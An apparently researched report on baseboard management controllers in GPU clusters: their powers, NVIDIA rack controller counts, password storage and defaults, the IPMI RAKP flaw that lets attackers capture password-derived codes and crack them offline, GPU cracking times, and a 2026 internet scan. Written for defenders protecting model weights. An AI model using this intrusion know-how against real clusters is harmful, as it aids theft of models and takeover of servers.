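# Baseboard management controllers and out-of-band networks as attack surface in GPU clusters

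## What a baseboard management controller is and what it can do

A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. They can use it to switch the server on and off, see its screen, type as if at its keyboard, choose what it boots from and replace the low-level software in its chips. Nearly all servers have one, including those in GPU clusters, the large groups of machines with graphics processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The controllers are usually connected to an out-of-band management network, which is separate from the network that carries the servers' ordinary traffic. An intruder who takes over a controller gains the administrator's powers over the server, which in a GPU cluster may hold an AI model that its owner doesn't want copied.

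The host consists of the server's main processors, memory, disks and operating system. Firmware is software that runs when a device starts and is stored in the device's own flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The host's firmware (the BIOS, or its modern successor UEFI) initializes the main processors and loads the operating system. The controller's firmware is a separate program stored on its own chip. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), describes controllers as components that operate separately from both the operating system and the host's firmware, and allow remote control even when the system is shut down.

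### A second computer inside the server

In his 2026 talk *Lights Out*, the security researcher HD Moore calls the controller "an always-on server attached to your server". This is almost literally true, because the controller has its own processor, memory and flash storage. Most controllers run their own copy of Linux, though the iLO 4 from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) runs a commercial real-time operating system. The controller also keeps its own list of user accounts, so a person with full rights on the host's operating system may have no account on the controller, and vice versa. SecurityWeek reported in 2023, citing official US guidance, that many controllers do not connect to the systems organisations use to manage staff accounts, so their logins have to be managed separately. Newer products can often use a company's central directory.

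The remote functions work through several internal connections between the controller and the host. Supermicro's manual for a recent generation of its servers, *BMC Baseboard Management Controller*, describes the AST2600, a controller chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. The chip includes a simple graphics processor, which the host reaches over PCI Express, the standard internal link for expansion devices. Because the host's screen image is produced on the chip, the controller can send it over the network. The chip also imitates a keyboard and mouse over a USB connection to the host.

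Unlike the host, the controller runs on an auxiliary power supply that is live whenever the server has mains electricity. When a technician plugs in a new server, the controller starts and answers on the network while the host is still off, before the host's firmware or operating system has loaded. The controller keeps running after the host shuts down, and Moore points out that only cutting the mains stops it.

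For a company with thousands of servers, the controller is often the only practical way to reach a machine that has gone wrong. Ordinary remote login depends on the host's operating system and network software, which have failed when a server hangs or fails to start. A new server has no operating system to log in to. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* gives monitoring, reconfiguration and recovery in very large or physically inaccessible sites as the reasons for having controllers, and InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* names GPU infrastructure among the places that depend on them. Without controllers, someone has to go to each machine with a keyboard and a monitor, which is manageable for ten servers but impractical for thousands. Switching controllers off is therefore not a realistic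 defence for a large cluster.

### What one login allows

Power control is the simplest function. Supermicro's manual lists six variants, from a graceful shutdown, in which the operating system closes its programs first, to an immediate cut without warning. The most drastic simulates unplugging the power cable. Power returns after 10 to 20 seconds, and the controller restarts along with everything else.

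Engineers call the remote keyboard and screen KVM, for keyboard, video and mouse. The administrator opens it in a web browser and sees what a monitor plugged into the server would show, from the first firmware messages onward. This includes the firmware's setup menus, which an ordinary remote login cannot reach because they appear before the operating system starts. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* compares the remote console on that GPU server to a physical monitor and keyboard at the front of the system.

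Virtual media lets an administrator attach a disk image, a single file with the contents of a whole disk, to the host over the network. The controller reads the image from a file server and presents it to the host as a drive, which the host can start from. Supermicro's controllers offer three virtual drives. Combined with power control and a choice of boot device, this is a normal way to install an operating system on a new server without physically handling it. Someone who has control of the controller can also start the host from software they choose, regardless of what is installed on its disks.

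The serial console is a text-only channel to the host that needs very little bandwidth and works well with scripts. OpenBMC, an open-source controller firmware, offers it over an encrypted connection. According to OpenBMC's *Network Security Considerations*, the host is responsible for any password prompt on that console. Logging in to the controller therefore doesn't automatically log a user in to the operating system, but it does give them access to the login prompt, the power switch and the virtual disk drive.

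Of the controller's functions, firmware updates reach the lowest level of the machine, because they change the code it runs first. Supermicro's feature list includes remote updates for the BIOS, the controller itself and smaller programmable chips on the boards, all without a helper program on the host. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes the DGX B300's web interface, which offers firmware updates alongside the power buttons, remote console, temperature and fan readings, and GPU inventory. The interface also manages user accounts, so an administrator can create other administrators.

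Controllers also have roles with fewer privileges than Administrator. Supermicro's are User and Operator, and IPMI, the older of two protocols for talking to controllers, has similar levels plus a lower one named Callback. Moore extracted the privilege levels that different makers' firmware assigns to IPMI commands. Operator was enough to change the host's power state in 24 of 25 product entries, and Callback was enough for the serial console in 19 of 22. These are the levels written in the firmware. A given device may enforce stricter ones, which Moore treats as a separate measurement. Still, an organisation that gives out Operator accounts as safe, limited access is probably granting more control than it realises.

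### A port of its own, or a share of the host's

A controller can reach the network through a dedicated port or through one that it shares with the host. A dedicated port has its own cable to the management network. Because that cable ends at its own switch port, the network's owner can apply different rules to the controller's traffic. NVIDIA's DGX B300 has a one-gigabit-per-second port for its controller and eight 800-gigabit-per-second ports for traffic between GPU servers. The lower speed hardly matters for sensor readings and keystrokes.

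In the shared arrangement, the controller uses the host's network card instead of its own socket, connecting to the card through an internal link that follows a standard called NC-SI. The card sorts incoming traffic between the controller and the host by hardware address and by VLAN, a label that lets one physical network carry several separate ones. This saves a cable and a switch port per server. The drawback, as Moore describes it, is that the single switch port has a single set of access rules, written for the server. If that port faces the internet, the controller may be exposed as well.

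Many boards support both a dedicated and a shared port, and an IPMI command can switch the controller from one to the other. Moore found that this takes Administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines but only Operator rights on Huawei's. Supermicro also has a failover mode, in which the controller moves between the two ports. This helps when a management cable comes loose, but it can also put the controller on the servers' network without anyone having decided to, and a network diagram with two separate sets of cables will not show it.

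### IPMI and Redfish

Whichever port it uses, an administrator's software needs a protocol to communicate with the controller. The older protocol is IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, whose version 2.0 dates from 2004. It consists of short numeric commands, such as those to read a sensor, reset the host or make it start from the network next time. Over a network, the client sends these commands in a session it opens with a username and password. Host software can send the same kind of command over an internal connection. The standard allows vendors to add their own commands, and they have done so. Moore catalogued 1,294 distinct commands from 19 vendors that reach the host in some way, from reading crash records to opening the console. Finding out what IPMI permits on a particular server therefore requires studying the vendor's additions as well as the standard.

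Redfish is the newer standard, meant to replace IPMI. It works like a web service and runs over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that browsers use. Each part of the server (a processor, a network card, a user account) has an address on the controller. A program reads from that address to learn the part's state or writes to it to change something. This suits operators who automate server management, since almost any programming language can make web requests. It also brings the common weaknesses of web software into the controller.

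Redfish is far from fully replacing IPMI. The DGX B300 supports both protocols, and Supermicro's recent servers ship with IPMI's network port enabled. Among the 126,151 addresses that answered Moore's scan of the public internet, 67 percent responded to Redfish and 32 percent to IPMI. About 22 percent of those addresses were decoys that researchers and defenders set up to attract attackers, so these figures should be read with caution. Moore's sample of 130,448 devices inside company networks contained no detected decoys, and 56 percent of them responded to IPMI. Neither sample is specific to GPU clusters. But the 2004 protocol is clearly still in daily use, and its login procedure gives unauthenticated users data they can use to guess passwords.

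### Few suppliers, many brands

Servers sold under different brands often have controllers from the same few suppliers. ASPEED had 70 percent of the world market for controller chips in November 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and DIGITIMES describes it as dominating the sector. It also supplies the controllers for servers with NVIDIA's chips, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Its competitor Nuvoton expects faster growth in 2027, with cloud companies among its new customers, according to Liu (2026). The firmware also comes from a small number of suppliers. American Megatrends International (AMI) makes MegaRAC, which many server makers ship, and AMI's *MegaRAC Development Kit for the AST2600 BMC* pairs it with ASPEED's chip. HPE has iLO, Dell has iDRAC, and Supermicro has its own line. These firmware families increasingly use code from OpenBMC. Moore lists Supermicro, Dell,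 NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud operators among those that build on it, and Supermicro's manual confirms this for the company's recent servers. In the last quarter of 2025, Dell had 10.0 percent of worldwide server revenue and Supermicro had 9.3 percent, while 53.2 percent went to contract manufacturers selling directly to customers, according to Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of the market research firm IDC. A flaw in shared firmware can therefore affect many brands of server at once. When NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware, they noted that the same code was widely used well beyond NVIDIA's products. Fixes have to go from AMI to each server maker, and then to each operator.

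### Outside the host's view

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. "Trusted" here means only that the system's security depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy.

An AI company often needs to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The weights are stored on disks when the model is idle and in the GPUs' memory while it runs. A company can restrict who logs in to those machines, record every file that programs open and scan for malicious software, but all of these measures run on the host. The controller can restart the host into a different operating system or replace the firmware beneath the existing one. The controller is therefore part of the weights' trusted computing base, even though it stores none of them. The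 people who write its firmware and everyone with an administrator account on it are also part of that base.

Software on the host can inspect almost nothing on the controller. Antivirus programs and similar tools inspect the processes, files and memory of the machine they run on, but the controller runs its processes on a separate processor and stores its files on a separate chip. Its network traffic passes through its own port, or through a shared network card that separates it from the host's traffic before it reaches the host's operating system. NSA (2023), the US National Security Agency's announcement of its guidance on controllers, warns that intruders can use them to control a server remotely while bypassing traditional security tools.

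The host can see some of the controller's actions. A virtual disk appears in the host's list of USB devices, and a forced restart leaves a gap in its logs. But a keystroke from the remote console reaches the operating system as a USB keyboard keystroke, which doesn't identify who typed it or what country they were in. Some controllers can also access the host's memory directly, and Moore notes that the operating system cannot detect this.

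The host can request the controller's firmware version or event log, but the controller's firmware generates the response, so an intruder who has replaced that firmware controls the response. To check a controller, an operator needs something outside both the host and the controller, such as the management network's switches or a separate chip that examines the controller's firmware before it runs.

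## Management processors and networks in a GPU cluster

An ordinary server has one baseboard management controller, but a rack of GPUs has dozens, because the network cards, the switches between the GPUs, the power supplies and the boards that carry the GPUs have controllers too. NVIDIA's published designs show 89 of these controllers in the DGX GB200, a rack with 72 GPUs.

### The parts of an NVL72 rack

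An NVIDIA NVL72 is a rack whose 72 GPUs share a fast internal network, NVLink, and can work as one large processor. NVIDIA's (2025) user guide for the GB200 version lists 18 compute trays, nine NVLink switch trays and two Ethernet switches for management. Each compute tray is a server with two CPUs, four GPUs, disks and one operating system. Its management controller has a dedicated one-gigabit port and does the same job as in any other server.

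Each GB200 tray also has two BlueField-3 cards, which carry its storage traffic and the traffic that installs its operating system. A BlueField is a network card with its own processors, and NVIDIA's manual compares it to a server inside the server. The card has its own BMC, which can restart it, open its serial console and send it new software to boot. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, which covers the later GB300 rack, describes a mode in which all traffic through the card passes through a virtual switch on the card's processors before it reaches the host. An intruder with control of the card's BMC could therefore intercept traffic between a tray and its storage without access to the tray's main BMC, unless the card rejects unapproved software.

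An NVLink switch tray holds two switch chips and a small computer that runs its own operating system and sets up the routes between GPUs. The tray's BMC handles recovery and attestation, in which a device gives a signed report of the firmware it is running. Eight power shelves supply the rack, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* shows a BMC port on the front of each. The shelves hold no data worth stealing, but someone who controlled them could probably stop all 72 GPUs, because a full restart of the rack begins with switching off all eight shelves.

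### The count

NVIDIA sells these racks in units of eight, and each unit has 576 GPUs. The table gives counts for one rack and for one eight-rack unit. The GB300 has fewer controllers because each of its trays has one BlueField card instead of two.

| Controllers on | GB200 rack | Eight GB200 racks | GB300 rack | Eight GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 144 | 18 | 144 |
| GPU assemblies | 18 | 144 | 18 | 144 |
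| BlueField cards | 36 | 288 | 18 | 144 |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 72 | 9 | 72 |
| Power shelves | 8 | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| **Total** | **89** | **712** | **71** | **568** |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The GB200 guide shows one controller for the GPU assembly in each tray, and the table assumes the same for the GB300. It is also unclear how many of the BlueField controllers are on the network in practice. The user guide shows them connected to the rack's management switches, but NVIDIA's *Manual Rack Import Process*, the instructions for entering a rack in the cluster software, describes those ports as "not used in production" and allows the installer to leave them out. The published port list shows no external port for the GPU assembly's controller, so a GB200 rack has either 71 or 35 controllers directly on the management network, depending on which document the installers followed.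 An operator can find out which only by checking the cables. The table leaves out the two management switches, which also have management ports, because the documents don't list a BMC for them.

The servers that run the cluster add more BMCs. NVIDIA's GB300 design assumes 12 management servers, each with a BMC. Cisco's (2026) version of that design adds at least 12 storage servers, also with a BMC each, which brings the total for eight GB300 racks to 592 BMCs. The appliances that manage the InfiniBand network between racks come with Dell's BMC, iDRAC, so even an all-NVIDIA cluster contains another maker's controllers.

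The DGX B300, a more conventional server with eight GPUs, needs far fewer controllers. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for that model lists three per server on the management network: the server's own and those of two BlueField cards. With one more on the GPU assembly, a unit of 72 servers has 288 controllers for the same 576 GPUs, not counting power equipment. Most of the difference comes from the GB200 having twice as many separate hosts per GPU.

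The 144 main controllers in an eight-rack unit run the same firmware, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them, and the totals overstate the number of independent ways in. The number of different firmware families matters more to an attacker, while both numbers matter to a defender because every device needs patching and monitoring. NVIDIA's *Overview* of rack firmware updates has separate packages for the main controller, the GPU assembly's controller, the switch tray's controller and the power shelf's controller. It lists firmware for the BlueField card but no separately named package for the card's controller, so an operator working from that list would need to check that those controllers get updates too.

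### Controllers beside the GPUs

The controller on the GPU assembly has no equivalent in an ordinary server. NVIDIA sells the assembly as HGX to server makers, who build the rest of the machine around it, and calls the controller the HGX management controller (HMC). In the eight-GPU server covered by NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, the main controller is on the motherboard tray with the main processors, and the HMC is on the GPU tray with the GPUs and the NVLink switch chips.

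Administrators normally reach the HMC through the main controller. In the GB200 user guide, every request for the HMC goes to the main controller's network address and uses that controller's username and password. Administrators can use these requests to restart the HMC, clear its event log, update its firmware or reset it to factory settings. NVIDIA warns that a forced restart may also restart the host or cause data loss.

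NVIDIA treats administrator access to the HMC itself as a step beyond those powers, and it has twice had to fix a flaw that allowed it. In March 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) relayed a warning that someone with administrator access to the main controller of an eight-GPU Hopper server could gain the same access to the HMC. The flaw had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Six months later INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, recorded a flaw with the same effect in the GB200, GB300 and B300.

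An attacker must already control the main controller to exploit either flaw. The flaws still matter because the HMC has its own processor and storage, so an intruder's code may remain there after the operator wipes and reinstalls the main controller. Cleaning up after a break-in therefore has to include both controllers.

AMD's accelerators have a similar part, the satellite management controller, which runs OpenBMC and accepts Redfish requests. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) covers three flaws in the controller on AMD's MI300X. In all three, the controller didn't properly check the contents of Redfish requests before acting on them. One flaw let an attacker crash the controller's services with certain special characters, another allowed the same with a series of manipulated requests, and the third let a request delete files from the controller's root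 directory. These flaws are milder than NVIDIA's two because the attacker already needed privileges and could cause an outage or damage data, but not take control of the machine. The fix came in a GPU firmware bundle and the motherboard's BIOS was not affected, so an operator who follows only BIOS updates would have missed it.

### One command, from the management server to a tray

In NVIDIA's clusters, administrators manage the 712 controllers from a head node, a server that runs the company's Base Command Manager software to install, start and monitor the rest of the cluster. For example, an administrator can use the head node to restart a compute tray that has stopped responding.

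The administrator issues a power command on the head node, and the software looks up the tray's record. According to NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries*, that record assigns the tray's power control to its BMC, using Redfish by default or IPMI if the operator prefers. The software also looks up the BMC's username and password, then sends the request over a network connection that the head node reserves for this purpose, separate from the one it uses to install operating systems.

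From there the request crosses the cluster's large Ethernet switches to one of the two small management switches in the tray's rack, which sends it through a one-gigabit copper port to the tray's controller. The controller checks the password and the account's role, then cuts and restores the power. If the request concerned the GPU assembly instead, the controller would pass it to the HMC inside the tray.

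A management network may share switches with user traffic even when it is described as separate. *Key Components* says the devices on this network "should be physically isolated from system users". Within the rack they mostly are, since the controllers have their own cables and switches. But in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the GB200, those switches connect to the same central Ethernet switches that carry storage and user traffic. VXLAN keeps the networks apart by wrapping each packet in an outer one that marks which network it belongs to. The B300 design works the same way, and so does Cisco's, in which eight racks connect their management switches to the shared network through 32 links of 100 gigabits per second.

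Sharing switches between the two networks is a reasonable economy, and NVIDIA openly calls the separation logical. The separation therefore depends on how the shared switches are configured. An intruder who could change that configuration could probably open a path between the two networks without moving a cable. The switches' own management ports are also on the management network, so a foothold there brings an intruder closer to the switches that are supposed to contain the intrusion.

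NVIDIA's *BCM Networking Setup* assigns addresses in large blocks, with one for the management servers, another for power equipment and InfiniBand switches, and one for each group of four racks. Each four-rack block puts a few hundred controllers in the same subnet. NVIDIA's design also announces routes for the management network to the customer's own network, which gives the customer's routers a path to it. Whether an office computer can then connect to a controller depends on the filters the customer sets at the border between the two networks.

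### Machines on both networks

Some machines need access to both sides, the most important being the head node. It has one connection to the network used to install the other machines and another to the management network. In the GB200 user guide, it also has a third connection, to the company's network or, if the operator allows it, the internet. There are usually two head nodes for reliability, and NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* requires that both can reach every controller network.

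The same checklist also puts the controller for Slurm, the program that assigns users' jobs to GPUs, on the head node. Every compute tray therefore has to communicate with the head node in normal operation. Each tray also checks it for a newer operating system image at startup. So a server that can cut the power to every machine in the cluster also controls what software they run, and offers network services to machines on which users run their own code. This makes it a very attractive target, but the arrangement is practical because a tool that reinstalls broken machines needs to control both their power and their software.

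Three more servers run administrative services under Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. They connect to both the installation network and the network for managing NVLink switches. *Manual Rack Import Process* notes that the switch management network is often the same one the controllers use. A list of machines that bridge the two sides should therefore start with the two head nodes and these three servers.

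The head node also has a BMC on the same management network as the trays' BMCs. An attacker who takes over the head node's BMC can take over the head node, and through it control the trays' BMCs.

### Where the passwords are

To restart a tray without a person present, Base Command Manager has to log in to the tray's controller. It therefore needs the actual password, because a one-way hash can only be used to check a password that someone else supplies. The password has to be available at any hour because NVIDIA's software recovers failed jobs and isolates faulty machines automatically. Other cluster managers, such as the open-source OpenStack Ironic, also log in to controllers on an administrator's behalf and need the actual passwords.

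Under NVIDIA's checklist, installers set the controller's username, password and privilege level once for a whole category of trays. Under the import instructions, they also remove the controller settings from each tray's record so that the tray inherits them from its category. If an operator follows this and puts all its GB200 trays in one category, a single password gives access to all 144 main controllers in an eight-rack unit. A different password for each tray would limit the access gained from one stolen password, but would do little against an intruder on the head node, who could read or use all the passwords.

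The import records for switch trays and power shelves are text files that contain usernames and passwords. A switch tray's record has two pairs, one for its operating system and one for its BMC. NVIDIA provides a script that prompts the installer for both passwords and writes them, unencrypted, into the file for every switch tray on the list. A power shelf's record also has two pairs, and NVIDIA's example shows a default password in both. Unless the installer deletes these files after the import, copies of the passwords remain outside the cluster manager, where backups may pick them up. Importing an old file again also overwrites the current settings without a warning, including any password that has changed since.

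These choices make sense when a team has to bring hundreds of devices into service, but they are poor ones to keep for years. NVIDIA's current installation guide has a chapter on hardening Base Command Manager, placed before the one on preparing machines for installation.

### Default passwords and how they return

NVIDIA's manuals warn repeatedly about default passwords. The BlueField manual tells users to first log in to the card's controller and change its "global default password". Because the cards share this password, anyone who has read the manual for one knows the initial password of the others. An eight-rack GB200 unit has 288 of these controllers, and it is unclear whether installers record them at all, so they are probably the easiest controllers to overlook.

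On the GB200's compute trays, a factory reset returns the main controller's username and password to "admin". The controller prompts for new credentials at the first login, and NVIDIA advises changing them immediately, but this protects the tray only if the operator logs in first. NVIDIA also recommends turning IPMI off where nobody needs it. It is replacing the older "root" account on these controllers with one named "admin", so operators will need to update scripts and records that use the old name.

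Maintenance can restore a default password that was changed at installation. According to NVIDIA's firmware guide for the GB200, a new installation of the NVLink switch's operating system sometimes restores the factory password. The guide also requires a factory reset of the main controller and the HMC after anyone has used a debug token, a file that unlocks functions for diagnosing faults. The reset guards against leftovers from the debugging session, but it also restores the main controller's default login. A cluster of this size has trays under repair much of the time, so an operator would do well to test for default passwords after every repair.

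The firmware guide adds a smaller risk because its examples contain sample passwords, including one for the new "admin" account. An engineer in a hurry may paste the line unchanged and set a password that looks strong but is printed in a public manual. Some examples include the password in the command itself, so it can end up in the command history of the machine where the engineer typed it. The commands for adding the "admin" account also run on the tray's own operating system and don't require an existing controller password, so an administrator of the host can create an administrator account on its controller.

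## How the IPMI login gives away password material

Under IPMI 2.0, a controller responds to a login request by sending a code computed from the account's password, before the requester has authenticated. An intruder who can reach the controller can therefore obtain this code and test password guesses against it on separate hardware, without trying each guess as a login. The flaw is listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2013-4786, and NIST, the US standards institute, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10.

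### Who proves what, and when

The login exchange, RAKP (RMCP+ Authenticated Key-Exchange Protocol), lets the administrator and the controller each confirm that the other holds the account's password without sending it over the network. In IPMI 1.5, the administrator's software had to answer a challenge before the controller signed anything. Intel's specification for version 2.0 has both sides issue challenges, so that the software can also detect a system impersonating the controller.

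The two sides first agree on algorithms and exchange session numbers. Four messages follow:

1. The administrator's software sends a random number, a username and the privilege level it wants.
2. The controller replies with its own random number, the server's permanent ID and a code computed from that user's password. This proves that the controller knows the password.
3. The software checks the code and sends back one of its own. Only now has the administrator proved anything.
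4. The controller checks that code and confirms, and the session begins.

Before sending the second message, the controller checks that the session number is valid and that the named account can open a session. It doesn't check that the requester knows the password, because the requester proves that a step later.

The code is an HMAC, a short string that a standard formula produces from a secret key and a piece of text. Anyone who has both can reproduce the string, but the only practical way to get from the string back to the key is to guess. In symbols, the code in the second message is:

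code = HMAC(K, S₁ | S₂ | R₁ | R₂ | G | P | U)

K is the password. S₁ and R₁ are the session number and random number from the administrator's software, and S₂ and R₂ are the controller's. G is the server's ID, P the requested privilege level and U the username with its length. The bars mean the items are joined end to end.

The requester chose some of these values and received the others from the controller, so K is the only unknown. *File under... et tu, IPMI 2.0 specification?* (2013), by the security researcher Dan Farmer, explains that an attacker can put a guess in place of K, compute the code and compare it with the one the controller sent. If they match, the guess is right. Because the random numbers make every code different, attackers can't prepare a table of codes in advance, but they can still test guesses just as quickly.

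An attacker can test any number of password guesses against one reply. The attacker never sends the third message, so the controller detects no wrong password that would trigger an account lockout. A captured code stays useful until the password changes, so the attacker can test more guesses later with faster hardware.

The attacker needs the name of an existing account, but this is a weak obstacle. Many makers ship controllers with well-known usernames, and Farmer found that the controller's reply reveals whether an account exists. When NVIDIA's researchers audited AMI's firmware, they confirmed that the 2013 flaw was still there and found that they could identify valid usernames from the controller's response time.

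The specification's optional SHA-256 version of RAKP doesn't help much. SHA-256 is a stronger hash function than the original SHA-1, but this version computes the code from the same inputs, so an attacker can test guesses in the same way. The only standard option that omits the code also omits the password check. Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs* (2013) describes the resulting flaw, known as cipher zero, which lets anyone with a valid username log in with any password.

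### Passwords that the controller can read back

Like the cluster manager on the head node, the controller needs the actual password, not just a one-way hash, because it must compute the RAKP code itself with the password as the key. Moore therefore concludes that every controller that follows the specification stores its IPMI passwords in a recoverable form.

In 2013, Rapid7 found that Supermicro's controllers stored passwords as plain text. Makers now encrypt them, but the controller must decrypt them unattended, so the decryption key must be on the same board. According to Moore, OpenBMC derives the key from a file stored next to the passwords, so someone who copies both can read the password of every account on that machine. Supermicro builds one key into its firmware, which anyone can download, and that key decrypts the exported password database of any controller running the same firmware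 family. Lenovo gives each board its own key inside a security chip, so a theft exposes only one board's passwords.

Giving each board its own key helps less when many boards share a password, as all the compute trays in an NVIDIA cluster may. Passwords can also leak through broken hardware, since a faulty tray returned to its manufacturer for repair could still hold a working one. CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, a July 2013 alert, lists unclear instructions for erasing passwords as one of the protocol's problems. It recommends destroying the flash chip or the motherboard if the manufacturer offers no procedure for erasing them.

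### How long a factory password lasts

How useful a leaked code is to an attacker depends on how many passwords they would have to try. Supermicro's factory passwords consist of ten capital letters, which gives 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. The security company Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour (Help Net Security, *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 2026). That works out to about 39 billion guesses per second, or roughly 5 billion per GPU. On average, they would find the right password after 30 minutes.

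Lava's test on HPE's factory passwords suggests that this estimate is cautious. Those passwords have eight characters, each a capital letter or a digit, so there are 36^8 (2.8 trillion) possibilities. A server with eight RTX 6000 PRO cards tried them all in 32 seconds, or about 88 billion guesses per second. At that speed, trying every password in Supermicro's format would take 27 minutes. In 2013 Farmer was amazed that cracking programs could make 20 million guesses per second, and at that speed the Supermicro search would have taken 82 days.

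Each additional capital letter multiplies the work of cracking a password by 26. Going from ten random capitals to 16 multiplies it by 26^6, about 309 million, so a one-hour search would take 35,000 years. Adding lowercase letters and digits gives 62 choices per character instead of 26, and the search for a random 16-character password would then take 39 billion years.

Some attackers have far more than eight GPUs. Each guess is independent, so the work divides evenly among any number of GPUs. The table applies Lava's rate to eight GPUs and to 100,000, roughly the number an attacker with a very large AI cluster could use.

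| Random password | Possibilities | Eight GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 capital letters | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1 hour | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 letters (both cases) and digits | 8.4 × 10^17 | 8 months | 29 minutes |
| 12 letters (both cases) and digits | 3.2 × 10^21 | 2,600 years | 76 days |
| 16 capital letters | 4.4 × 10^22 | 35,000 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 letters (both cases) and digits | 4.8 × 10^28 | 39 billion years | 3.1 million years |

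A random 16-character password drawn from the larger set of characters is therefore enough against any attacker for the foreseeable future, and it takes no extra effort when software generates and stores it. IPMI 2.0 passwords can't be much longer, since notes in code that OpenBMC hosts put the limit at 20 bytes. In the common setup where the password also protects the session, Intel's specification recommends filling all 20 bytes with a 160-bit key, compared with 47 bits for ten random capital letters.

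These times apply only to random passwords. Attackers try common words, names and known factory formats first, so they may need only minutes to crack a long password that a person made up.

GPU clusters contain the fastest hardware for guessing passwords. Someone who rents or breaks into an eight-GPU server can run the guesses on that server.

### Lava's 2026 scan

Lava scanned the public internet on 6 May 2026 and found 36,872 addresses that answered IPMI requests. Of these, 24,650, or 67 percent, returned a password-derived code to someone who hadn't logged in. Moore's separate scan the same year counted 24,129. About 39 percent of the vulnerable servers were in the United States, according to Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers*, and more than half of the responding controllers were Supermicro's.

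The researchers then tested how guessable the passwords were. On 2,340 addresses, a named account such as ADMIN or root had a password from a public wordlist, and many of these were cracked within minutes. Another 6,240 addresses matched a weak password for an empty username, a leftover from controllers that allow anonymous accounts. BTW Media warns against combining the two figures into one rate of cracked passwords, because they describe different kinds of account. Anyone with a wordlist could have gained access to thousands of these controllers without using GPUs.

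The result most relevant to AI companies came from two servers at a US provider that rents out whole GPU servers. The provider's published policy permits security testing. The servers had neighbouring addresses, and both used Supermicro's current X13DEM board. Lava captured a code from each and recovered both passwords. Each password was ten capital letters, the format Supermicro prints on a sticker on the chassis, so the provider had apparently put the servers into service without changing the passwords. The researchers didn't log in. They reported the problem the same day, and the provider closed off access.

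Until 2019, Supermicro's controllers shared the username ADMIN and the password ADMIN. That November, the company began giving each new system a unique password, printed on a sticker, to comply with a California law on connected devices. A unique password stops an intruder from using one machine's login on the next. Its ten random letters would also be enough if guesses could be tested only by logging in, but the RAKP code lets an intruder test them without doing so. In Rapid7's 2013 list of default logins for seven brands, only HP (now HPE) had a random password. It was eight characters long, and Lava's test server searched passwords of that length in 32 seconds.

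Lava notified Supermicro in June. According to Help Net Security, the company accepted that the attack was plausible with current GPUs and repeated its advice to change factory passwords during setup and restrict access to the management network. It also said it would review the password policy for future hardware and consider longer passwords or a wider range of characters. By the table's figures, a wider range alone would raise the time for eight GPUs from an hour to eight months, so longer passwords would help more. Neither change would protect servers already in use that still have their factory password. HPE sent only an automated acknowledgement, according to Lava.

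A recovered password usually works on more than IPMI. Michael Katchinskiy, Lava's head of security research, wrote on the company's blog that a controller's IPMI, Redfish and web interfaces often share the same accounts (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*). An administrator who uses only Redfish can therefore lose that password through a forgotten open IPMI port.

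The study is a limited measure of risk to AI. It counted addresses on one day, and an address can represent several machines or change owners. Some may have been decoys, as many were in Moore's scan. An IPMI reply doesn't indicate what a server computes, so how many of these machines run AI work is unknown, and two servers at one provider can't support an estimate for the industry. A leaked code also doesn't mean that anyone broke in. One exposed HPE login page carried a ransom note, so somebody had changed that controller's settings, but it isn't known how they got in or whether they encrypted anything.

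An internet scan also misses controllers that answer only on a private network, where a competently built GPU cluster keeps them. These controllers follow the same protocol, so an intruder who gets onto the management network can request codes from hundreds of them, and needs to crack only one code if they share a password.

### Why the flaw is still there

Farmer began studying IPMI in 2012 in a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In January 2013 he published a one-page warning, *IPMI*, which described the controller as a "small but powerful parasitic server" on the motherboard. Later that year he explained the RAKP flaw and reported a quick scan of about 1,000 internet hosts. Just over 5 percent had a manufacturer's default password, and a modest wordlist cracked another 5 to 10 percent of accounts. In July, Rapid7 published free tools to test for the problem, and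 the US government issued its alert.

The warnings drew little attention until larger scans showed how many machines were affected, according to Pwnie Awards' *The 2014 Pwnie Nominee For Best Server-Side Bug* (2014). In May 2014 Farmer and Moore found 230,000 controllers on the public internet. Constantin (2014), in *Many servers expose insecure out-of-band management interfaces to the Internet*, reports that 83 percent gave away password hashes and that guessing from a list of 4.7 million words cracked the hashes from 30 percent. Farmer ran that test on a home computer and warned that even a well-chosen password of 12 characters or fewer was suspect. For random passwords the warning was too pessimistic at the time, but an attacker with 100,000 of today's GPUs could try every 12-character combination of letters and digits in 76 days.

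Lava's 36,872 is less than a sixth of the 2014 figure. The two scans used different methods, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but many operators have probably taken their controllers off the public internet. The share of exposed controllers that leak has fallen much less, from 83 to 67 percent.

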